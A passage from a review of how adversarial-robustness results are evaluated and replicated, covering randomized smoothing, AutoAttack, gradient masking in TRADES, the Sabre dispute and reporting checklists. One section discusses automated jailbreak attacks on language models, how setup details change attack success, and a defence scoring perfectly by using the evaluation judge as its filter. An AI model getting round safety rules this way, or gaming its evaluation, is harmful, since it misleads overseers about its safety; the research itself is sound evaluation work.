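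Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a later version and added a memory to the classifier. The classifier stores every image it has processed, along with the answer it gave and the image's guaranteed region. If a new image falls inside a stored region but gets a different answer, the classifier replaces the new answer with the stored one. If two regions with different answers overlap, it shrinks the new region. No such conflict occurred in their experiments.

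Súkeník and colleagues object to this repair because it makes the answers depend on the order in which images arrive, so two devices with different histories can disagree about the same image. They also point out that the absence of conflicts proves little, because CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are so far apart that one could give every image a radius of 4 or 5 without justification and probably never see a conflict.

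They also calculated how much σ can vary between neighbouring images for a proof in the style of Cohen and colleagues to work. For CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, a neighbour's σ can be at most 4.7% lower than the image's own, and for ImageNet at most 0.6% lower. The limits are this tight because images have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the length of a random noise pattern that size varies by only about 1.3%. A classifier could therefore distinguish two slightly different noise levels and produce a different output for each, and the proof has to hold even for the worst possible classifier.

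Their own method keeps σ within such limits, but it barely helped the weaker classes. At a base σ of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes was 12.0 points, compared with 12.2 for ordinary smoothing.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) present a more flexible solution in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They prove that the guarantee holds as long as σ is constant within the guaranteed region, however much it changes elsewhere. One smoothed model selects σ from a short list, and its choice is guaranteed not to change within a radius R_σ. A second model then classifies the image using that σ, and its answer is guaranteed within R_c. The combined guarantee covers the smaller of the two radii. Both guarantees use random samples, so their chances of being wrong add up.

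On CIFAR-10, this improved on earlier input-dependent methods by 15.6% to 20.0% in relative terms at radii from 0.5 to 1, and took about 60% more computation at test time than ordinary smoothing. The theorem would also cover a σ chosen by predicted class, provided that the prediction that selects σ has its own guarantee. The third row of the table in the two-class example above lacks this guarantee.

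### Settings of the attack

Attacks have settings too, such as PGD's step size and the loss it tries to increase, and a badly chosen setting makes the model look more robust than it is.

Researchers can try many attack settings and keep the most successful result, although doing the same when tuning a model is a problem. Measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate, so more attempts can only bring it closer to the true value, except when a model has random components and an attack can succeed by luck. Attack settings may therefore differ by model, class or even image, and the attacker may use the true label. Comparisons still require equal effort in attacking the new method and the baseline, because attacking the baseline harder makes the new method look better than it should.

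Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, aimed to remove the need for hand tuning. They blame many inflated results on standard PGD's fixed step size, which strongly affects the attack's success, and on its usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class. When p_y is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all a model's raw scores by 1,000 would leave every predicted class unchanged but could disable the attack.

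Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −( z_y − highest other score ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 model had 79.7% accuracy when attacked with the cross-entropy loss and 41.2% when attacked with a version of the DLR loss.

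The improved attack, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. The step size starts at twice the test budget, and the attack checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack's settings are the same for every model and dataset, so researchers don't have to choose them for each paper.

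Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which the model's inventors had obtained using 180 restarts. The ranking of the models also changed. A CIFAR-10 model reported at 66.9% fell to 26.9%, while Mądry and colleagues' model, reported at 47.0%, fell only to 44.0%.

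### When a fixed attack isn't enough

Tuning an attack for each model can find more errors than using fixed settings. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tuned FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image. They combined three losses with several ways of taking steps to get 12 configurations, and used 32 trials to tune each one for each model. They then tested the best configurations on 1,000 separate images.

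The tuned attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the better of two single Auto-PGD attacks on 7 of 9 CIFAR-10 models and on all 3 ImageNet models. The best settings varied a lot, and across six of the CIFAR-10 models, the best initial step size for one configuration ranged from 0.031 to 0.299. Nearly all the top configurations used the DLR loss, so the choice of loss seems to carry over between models better than the step size does.

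Mura and colleagues compared their attack only with individual components of AutoAttack, so these results don't show that AutoAttack as a whole overestimates robustness. They also removed Auto-PGD's randomized starting procedure so that all the attacks had the same starting point. Tuning is fairly quick, though. With batches of 128 images and 200 steps, tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack, so tuning all 12 would take a little under an hour.

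FMN finds the smallest successful change to each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Researchers could then plot robust accuracy against budget for each class, without having to choose a budget for a class such as "cat".

Better attack settings alone aren't enough to test some defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers included adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen defences using only well-known techniques. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defence.

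One of the thirteen defenses keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can then change which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use for finding errors, even with better step sizes. This is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because attacks that follow its gradients fail, although adversarial examples still exist.

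Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so getting around all thirteen doesn't show that all defences fail. They also disagree with Croce and Hein less than it seems, since Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench also allows for stronger attacks by listing each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

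For CFA, DAFA and similar methods, AutoAttack is probably adequate in most cases, because the finished model is an ordinary network. If a defence instead chooses a setting by predicted class, researchers who ran AutoAttack with that setting fixed in advance would get an inflated figure, like the 84.1% in the two-class example.

### When TRADES only appears robust

Ordinary training methods can also produce gradient masking, even when nobody intends it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave these results:

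| | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

In the unstable run, an attack that uses no gradients did far more damage than PGD, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. That run is about half as robust, yet it looks better on clean accuracy and PGD-10. If those were the only measures used, keeping the best of several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights) would do much more harm than raising the score by a point or two through luck.

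Li and colleagues call a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy is at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings and counted the unstable ones:

| Batch size and learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 images, 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 images, 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 images, 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 images, 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
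| 512 images, 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A low β, small batches and a high learning rate make instability more likely. At β = 3, a modest change in batch size or learning rate can raise the number of failed runs from zero to all ten. Ten runs are too few to rule out rare failures, because a combination of settings that fails 25% of the time would produce no failures in ten runs about 6% of the time.

Their explanation is that the model can reduce the second term of the TRADES loss without becoming robust, by making adversarial examples hard for the training attack to find. In unstable periods, accuracy on attacked training images even rose above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. The gradient of the second term also jumped in these periods, while the gradient of the clean-image term stayed fairly steady.

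Some runs recovered on their own after a training step large enough to move the network out of the problem region. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding random noise. They measure how well the attack converges after each epoch and, if it converges badly, add the noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost exactly the level of the regular runs.

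Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual in practice. When Li and colleagues reduced it during training, as most papers do, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, but none were at β = 3 or β = 6:

| β | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Tuning β on these results with PGD-10 would make β = 1 look like the best choice, when it is by far the worst. Robustness would seem about the same at all three values, and clean accuracy is 7 points higher at β = 1 than at β = 6. The attack used for tuning therefore has to be strong enough to detect gradient masking, because testing the final model with AutoAttack comes too late to fix a poor choice of β.

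Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none in six at β = 3 or β = 6. The usual CIFAR-10 results with β = 6 are therefore probably unaffected. Methods that lower β for some classes are worth checking for instability on datasets with many classes. CFA's formula, with the constant used for TRADES on CIFAR-10, would lower β from 6 to 3.3 for a class with 5% robust training accuracy, and many CIFAR-100 classes are hard enough to make such low accuracy plausible. But Li and colleagues varied only the shared β, so it's unclear whether low values for a few classes would have the same effect.

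### What to report about seeds

A single run is weak evidence about a method when identical settings can lead to two such different outcomes. If the true rate of instability is 70% for the combination in which seven of ten runs were unstable, three new runs would all be unstable about 34% of the time and all regular about 3% of the time. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same settings.

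An average over several runs can hide instability. In Li and colleagues' experiments, regular runs averaged 20.1% under AutoAttack and unstable ones 12.9%. A mix of three regular and seven unstable runs would average about 15%, which describes neither kind. Researchers should therefore state how many seeds they used and give the result of each run, or at least the lowest and highest. They should test every run, not just the one they publish, with AutoAttack or an attack that doesn't depend on gradients. If they discard or retrain a run because it looks unstable, they should report the rule and how often they applied it, since anyone who uses the method will have to do those extra runs too.

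### Evaluation settings for language models

For language models, robustness usually means following the developer's safety rules despite prompts designed to get around them. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack, and use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether the responses are harmful. Each stage adds settings that have no counterpart in image classification.

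Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured the effect of some of them. They ran one automated attack on one openly available model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and changed only details that papers often leave out:

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template, strict filtering of the attack's text | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
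| Looser filtering, from a widely used implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the fixed text that software places around each message, and a system message gives the model general instructions. Beyer and colleagues consider all of these set-ups reasonable. Even with a system message, attack success varied by 14 points, a difference that could easily hide the effect of a new defence or be mistaken for one.

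Some of the variation may be noise, because safety datasets are small. Beyer and colleagues note that common ones contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that papers often use only a subset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, without documenting the selection. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a problem very similar to choosing a threshold by the true label. A defence could use the evaluation's own judge as a filter and block every response the judge flags as harmful, which would earn it a perfect score by definition, even if the judge missed many harmful responses. They also point out that companies often update their models without announcing it. A later team may then be testing a different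 model under the same name, in which case it could not repeat the experiment however detailed the original paper was.

The closest equivalent of a per-class setting would be a safety filter with a separate threshold for each category of harm. Beyer and colleagues' overview of evaluation problems doesn't list such thresholds, but the reasoning about image classes applies to them. A filter can legitimately score a text for each category and compare each score with that category's threshold, because this requires only the text. An evaluation that picks each prompt's threshold by its category label in the benchmark gives the filter information it wouldn't have in use. Tuning these thresholds on small samples is also risky. If 150 prompts are split equally among ten categories, each category has 15, and a success rate of 50% within a category has a standard error of 13 points.

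Choosing a new threshold for each benchmark can be even more misleading. Researchers often use one set of prompts to measure how many harmful requests a filter blocks and another to measure how many harmless ones it wrongly refuses. Any filter would score perfectly on both if its threshold were very strict for the harmful set and very loose for the harmless set. Users get a single version of the filter, so both scores have to come from the same thresholds.

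## What happened when robustness results were repeated

Hardy (2022), in *[Re] An Implementation of Fair Robust Learning*, rebuilt FRL from its published description. FRL, a method by Xu and colleagues, adjusts loss weights and training margins for each class. Hardy used Google Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's computers. Its limits ruled out the original network and dataset, so Hardy trained a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The whole project, available in the repository *Fair Robust Modeling*, takes about 10 GPU hours to run.

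Hardy compared four findings with the original paper:

| Original finding | Hardy's result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training leaves classes with unequal clean and robust accuracy | Same |
| It widens gaps that were already there | Same |
| Giving more weight to the errors of weak classes narrows the gaps | Same |
| Larger training margins make the weakest classes more robust | The gaps narrowed, but the weakest classes did not become more robust |

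The results in the last row are compatible, because a gap can also narrow when the stronger classes get worse. Hardy found that larger margins led to some loss of performance.

The failure has several possible causes. The hard classes in Fashion-MNIST may differ from "cat" and "deer" in ways that matter for margins, or the simple network may have been too small to benefit from stronger training attacks. Hardy also had trouble tuning the settings thoroughly, and the published values of FRL's constants were for other datasets. The two conflicting versions of FRL's margin update may also have contributed. Hardy sent Xu and colleagues a draft and got no reply.

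Two more experiments would narrow down the cause. Running Hardy's code on CIFAR-10 with the original network and constants would test the implementation. If larger margins then helped the weakest classes, training the original network on Fashion-MNIST would separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

The class gap and the benefit of reweighting both appeared again in the replication with a different dataset and network, so they probably don't depend on a narrow choice of settings. The benefit of reweighting also fits DAFA's results, where loss weights helped the worst class much more than margins did. The effect of DAFA's margins was small enough that it could easily disappear in a less carefully tuned experiment.

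Ahn's study of adversarial training on CIFAR-100 also gives some independent support to the second finding. Ahn attributes the class gaps mainly to some classes being harder to learn from clean images, a difference that adversarial training then magnifies. Stronger training attacks added little robustness and did increasing harm to clean accuracy and fairness.

### When the paper and the code describe different attacks

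Hardy had to change the data and the network. In 2026, another team replicated *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. The team used the same data and network as the original study but still got different numbers, partly because the attack described in the paper differed from the one in its code.

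A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then overlap, and an attacker can use the overlap to raise one class's score while lowering another's. Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on toy classifiers. Each input contains numbers between 0 and 1 that count as evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to m numbers, where m is the bottleneck width, and then computes k class scores. When k is larger than m, the class directions have to overlap.

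For such a network, there is a formula for the small change δ that does most to raise the score of class t relative to class s:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ( w_t − w_s )

W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

The replication supported the paper's three main claims about these toy models: PGD finds changes close to the ones the formula predicts, robustness falls as the ratio k/m rises, and attacks transfer between separately trained networks if their class directions are arranged similarly. For the first claim, Stevinson and colleagues measured cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 between PGD's changes and the formula's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The replicators got 1.00 for all three network sizes. They think their values are higher because they let PGD keep improving, whereas the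 original attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed.

Stevinson and colleagues had used random directions as a baseline, which gave similarities of about 0. The replicators also tried a harder baseline, keeping only the random changes that fooled the network. This gave similarities of 0.64 for the smallest network, 0.43 for the middle one and 0.21 for the largest. PGD still matched the formula much better, but in the smallest network a good part of the agreement comes from selecting attacks that work.

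The robust accuracies differed much more:

| Bottleneck width and source | k/m = 1 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 3 | k/m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 2, paper | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Width 2, released code | 98.6% | 80.1% | 34.3% | 11.4% |
| Width 2, replication | 100% | 79.5% | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Width 5, paper | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |
| Width 5, released code | 95.0% | 97.0% | 66.4% | 36.7% |
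| Width 5, replication | 97.3% | 70.5% | 50.6% | 30.1% |

The results differ most for ten classes and a width of 5, where robust accuracy was 87.2% in the paper, 97.0% with the released code and 70.5% in the replication. Stevinson and colleagues describe an attack with 50 steps and five restarts. According to the replicators, the released code had neither the random starting points nor the restarts, and it took smaller steps. The replicators followed the paper's description, and their attack was stronger than the one in the released code and found more errors.

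The replicators also trained for 20,000 steps, compared with 5,000 in the original, and they believe this is why their networks of width 2 were more robust. Their explanation is plausible, but longer training should raise robust accuracy while a stronger attack should lower it, and the results in the table differ in both. Running the stronger attack on the networks from the released code would show how much each contributes. It might also help explain the 87.2%, which matches neither of the other two figures. The published table may come from an earlier version of the code, or results may vary a lot between seeds.

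The overall fall in robustness is large enough to remain despite all this, but a secondary claim is less well supported. Stevinson and colleagues write that a wider bottleneck makes the network more robust at the same ratio of classes to dimensions. In their own results, this holds at three of the four ratios. In the replication, it clearly holds only at the highest ratio, and with two classes per dimension the wider network is 9 points worse.

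Stevinson and colleagues argue that features which often occur together move to right angles with each other so that they interfere less. The replicators also found that this happened only when the bottleneck was wide enough. When it was too narrow, the features moved towards a shared direction instead.

### A defence with four versions of its code

Sabre is a defence that filters an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The paper introducing it reported that Sabre reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Carlini (2024) then changed one line of the evaluation code and reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%, as described in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

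The line replaced the gradient of Sabre's filter with a rough estimate. Researchers use this technique to attack defences that have no useful gradient, but Sabre's filter had one, so the replacement only weakened the attack. With the line changed, accuracy on MNIST at a test budget of 0.3 fell below 5%. It reached 0% when Carlini also increased the attack steps from 7 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

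Readers could have noticed the problem without any code. Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that a graph in the Sabre paper shows over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, so no model can classify more than 10% of the images correctly if the ten classes are equally common. On a speech dataset, Sabre was 84% accurate on unaltered recordings and 96% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. Sabre's inventors replied that the filter also removes noise from unaltered recordings. Carlini answered that leaving a recording unaltered would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

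The paper's baseline was also weak. The paper reported about 30% robust accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, although other researchers get over 90%. Sabre's developers said they had trained against 7-step PGD, whereas the usual figure comes from 40 steps. If that's right, the number of steps accounts for a gap of about 60 points, and a reader who compared only the scores would attribute the difference to Sabre.

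After Carlini reported the bug, Sabre's inventors released new code with an extra step that rounds pixel values. They told him the step had always been part of Sabre and that they had left it out of the paper because it was unimportant. They also told him privately to round to no decimals for MNIST, which makes every pixel black or white, and to one decimal for CIFAR-10.

This undisclosed setting greatly affected the attack's success rate. After Carlini fixed a second bug, in the gradient of the rounding step, the attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST images when Sabre rounded to no decimals and on 100% when it rounded to one. A 2017 defence that only rounds pixels to black or white had limited attacks to a 13% success rate, so the rest of Sabre seems to have added nothing. The new code also computes the number of decimals from ε, and switches from one to none when ε reaches 0.08. Someone who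 plotted Sabre's accuracy over a range of attack budgets, resetting ε each time, would therefore be testing two different defences without knowing it.

The third version rounded values elsewhere in the model and seemed to have 90% robust accuracy, until Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack and got 0%. The fourth version had no rounding. The supplied PGD attack raised its accuracy to 100%, although the paper had reported 93% under PGD. When Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, accuracy fell to 4%. The inventors said this version matched their original experiments, although they had earlier said that rounding was a necessary part of the defence.

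Most of this account comes from Carlini's side of the dispute, although he printed the inventors' reply in full and showed each change to the code. Carlini says the inventors accepted that the first attack worked. It's still unclear which code produced the published numbers, and nobody can properly reproduce them without that code.

### A re-evaluation that needed a correction

Bugs can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that feeds a network several resolutions of the same image and combines predictions from its intermediate layers. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. A team that included Carlini and Tramèr attacked the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and at first reported that it had almost no robustness left.

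Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and correctly limited the changes within each round to 8/255. But each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. Fort measured about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and 20 rounds could reach 160/255. From the sixteenth round on, the attacker could turn any image solid grey, so a score near zero would not be evidence of a weakness in this particular defence.

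Fort found the mistake by writing a separate version of the attack that kept track of the total change to each image. The results didn't match, so Fort read through the original code. The team acknowledged the error within days and corrected its figures. At a true budget of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

The main conclusion survived because the defence still lost most of its reported robustness. The team had attacked a simple demonstration version, which may be why its CIFAR-10 figure started at 62% instead of 72%. Fort tested a stronger version and got a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is similar to the 20% from Li and colleagues' regular TRADES runs, but Fort co-invented the defence, and the figure is an upper estimate that a better attack could lower.

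Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack. At a lecture, the audience saw two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images are very little evidence, and a short list makes chance agreement more likely. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that people misclassify some images altered within 8/255.

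### When the code no longer runs

Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, tried to rerun results on certified robustness, where a program proves that no change within the test budget can alter a model's answer. They used VeriGauge, a toolkit released with a survey of such programs. They had the original code and documentation, and most of their difficulties came from the software and hardware needed to run it.

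VeriGauge depended on an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, which needed an old version of Python that current operating systems no longer supply. Some of the other packages it listed were no longer available or wouldn't install. The toolkit also failed to use a modern graphics card, so Moulton and colleagues found an older computer with the same model of card as the original study. Their first full run used up the computer's memory. After they added 64 GB of swap space on disk, the next run got further but failed when it tried to reserve 18.5 GB on the 8 GB graphics card.

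In the end, they got 16 tests to run more or less successfully. They examined one closely, a network for MNIST with seven layers, and compared its clean accuracy with the published values. The labels suggest five versions of the network, trained in different ways:

| Version | Published | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95.00% | 0.05 points |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0 |
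| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96.00% | 0.89 points |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78.00% | 5.27 points |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28.00% | 7.87 points |

The last two differences, which Moulton and colleagues treat as a sign of poor reproducibility, may simply reflect a small test set in the rerun. All five rerun figures are whole percentages, as they would be with only 100 test images, while a figure such as 95.05% needs many more. With 100 images, the standard error would be about 3.7 points for Adv3 and 4.8 for Cadv3, so both differences would be within 1.7 standard errors. A slightly difficult set of images could have lowered both scores together. The number of test images is therefore worth checking first, before blaming the software or the original study.

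The case is still good evidence that research code can stop working within a few years, and it isn't unusual. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent over eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI and security published at four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 papers came with code or other materials. They could run 46% of these, and 20% gave the published results. If both percentages refer to all 298, about 137 ran and about 60 matched, so more than half of the code that ran gave different results.

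### Why repeated results differ

The causes in these cases call for different checks. Rerunning the original code is good at finding some of them and nearly useless for others:

| Cause | Case | Rerunning the original code | Rebuilding from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Sabre's rounding | Works if the code contains the value | Forces a guess |
| Paper and code disagree | Restarts in the toy-model attack | Tests the code's version | Tests the paper's version |
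| Software decay | VeriGauge | May be impossible | Avoids the old software |
| Evaluation bug | Sabre's gradient, or the attack that exceeded its budget | Repeats the bug | Can expose it |
| Changed data or network | FRL on Fashion-MNIST | Doesn't arise | Leaves several explanations open |

Getting the same number from the same code is weak evidence that a robustness evaluation is correct. Someone who reran the multi-round attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* would have got the same near-zero accuracy. Fort found the bug only because a separate implementation gave a different result.

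The categories also overlap. Sabre's rounding was missing from the paper, the code was inconsistent with the paper, and the rounding's gradient had a bug. *Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2024) has a more detailed checklist for graph neural networks, with separate items for whether hyperparameters are missing, whether the scripts contain wrong values that someone corrected later, and whether it's clear which version of the scripts produced the results. The last item would have been useful for both Sabre and the toy models.

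A result can hold up even when the paper leaves out information needed to reproduce it. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, examined attacks that aim to make a model treat groups of people unequally. They couldn't reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the code. After rewriting parts of it and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. In a neighbouring field, Ponticelli, Loos and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility study of "Robust Fair Clustering"*, confirmed the original claims about attacks on fair clustering, which groups data without disadvantaging particular kinds of people, and about a defence against them. They also tested additional datasets.

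### Has anyone hidden per-class settings?

There seems to be no documented case of a robustness paper whose researchers tuned settings by hand for each class and left out the values, so the evidence that this could cause problems is indirect. The closest case is Sabre, whose inventors used a different rounding precision for each dataset and disclosed it only in private. The known gaps in the per-class methods are different. FRL has two versions of its margin update, and CFA's instructions for TRADES leave out constants. Both methods compute their settings by rule, and both papers say that the settings differ by class.

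Some researchers already publish their per-class values. One later method that uses CFA's margin formula comes with a graph of the margins for all ten CIFAR-10 classes over 200 epochs. Working code also helps outside researchers. By rerunning CFA with its original code, Lee and colleagues could separate the effect of the per-class settings from that of weight averaging.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare. A reader who sees one training margin in a paper has no reason to suspect that there were ten, and could usually find out only by reading the code. About 60% of the papers in Olszewski and colleagues' survey had no code available.

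Language models could reduce the time such checks take. Olszewski and colleagues' eight person-years come to about ten days for each paper with materials, and *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* studies whether language models can take over part of this work. It covers only papers with available code. Language models seem suited to comparing a paper's list of settings with its code, and a margin stored as a list of ten numbers should be easy to spot.

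Language models may also help when there is no code. In 2024, Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist for robustness evaluations and screenshots from the Sabre paper, and asked for one thing that looked wrong. GPT-4 identified both the impossible accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack. Sabre's inventors objected that language models make factual errors and shouldn't judge research. Carlini had checked both answers, but had also told GPT-4 where in the paper to look. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could explain the flaws, but is weaker evidence that it would have found them in a whole paper.

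## Reporting standards and what they ask about per-class settings

Readers can compare a paper's settings with its code only if the paper lists them, but existing reporting standards leave room to omit per-class values. Suppose a team trains a CIFAR-10 model with a margin of 5.6/255 for "cat", 9.6/255 for "automobile" and values in between for the other eight classes, but its paper gives only the usual 8/255. The team could still meet several widely used standards.

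### Standards for testing a defence

Carlini and colleagues sort common flaws in robustness evaluations by severity. Failing to describe the attacks "including all hyperparameters" is in the most serious group. They also want researchers to explain how they chose each attack setting, so that others can repeat the attack and judge how far the researchers adapted it to the defence.

These items concern the attack on the finished model. The team in the example could describe AutoAttack at 8/255 in full and still leave out the training margins, because the February 2019 version of the checklist has no item for them. The checklist is more likely to reveal a test budget that differs by class, because authors have to state a precise threat model and justify the limits on the attacker.

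Two other recommendations come closer to covering training. One is to release the source code and the exact model evaluated. The other applies to defences with a tunable constant. If researchers believe a higher value makes the model harder to attack, they should show that a badly chosen value leaves it vulnerable. With per-class margins, they could set one class's margin to zero, retrain, and check that the class becomes less robust. If it doesn't, either the margin has little effect on that class's robustness or the test attack is too weak.

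Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list as a pass mark. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' models, don't satisfy them all.

The public leaderboard has stricter rules, but these also concern the finished model. In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude models that generally have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimization loop for each input. They run AutoAttack themselves, with the same budget for every class, and investigate further when the result seems unreliable. For one model, 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

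This set-up prevents some of the errors that per-class settings can cause at test time. The fixed budget rules out weaker attacks on hard classes, and the model receives only images, so it can't use the true label to select a setting. But a leaderboard entry lists the paper, network, venue, accuracies and any use of extra data, without the training settings. Croce and colleagues describe the leaderboard's budgets as matching those used in training. That would be untrue of the model in the example, but its entry wouldn't show the mismatch.

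### Checklists for describing experiments

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers that arrive without its checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, and four of them bear on settings:

| Topic | What authors should provide |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | For a new algorithm, a clear account of how to reproduce it |
| Code | The exact command and software environment, for baselines as well as the new method |
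| Experimental details | All training details, including hyperparameters and how the authors chose them |
| Computing resources | The cost of each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the project used more than the reported experiments |

"All training details" includes the ten margins, but NeurIPS lets authors put the full list in an appendix or with the code, as long as the important details are in the main paper. The team in the example could answer "yes" because the code contains the margins, even though the paper gives only one.

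The item on computing resources comes closest to requiring a tuning budget. If a team reports five final runs of 2 GPU hours each and a total of 110 GPU hours, readers can work out that it did about 50 other runs, but not how many were for the new method and how many for the baseline.

NeurIPS (2026) enforces its checklist lightly, telling reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This makes sense because punishing honest answers would encourage false ones, but it means the checklist relies on authors recognizing that per-class values are important.

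Much of what these standards ask for comes from Joelle Pineau's machine learning reproducibility checklist. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) reports that NeurIPS introduced the checklist in 2018 and required it for every submission the next year. NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged that its current series of checklists copies some of Pineau's exact wording.

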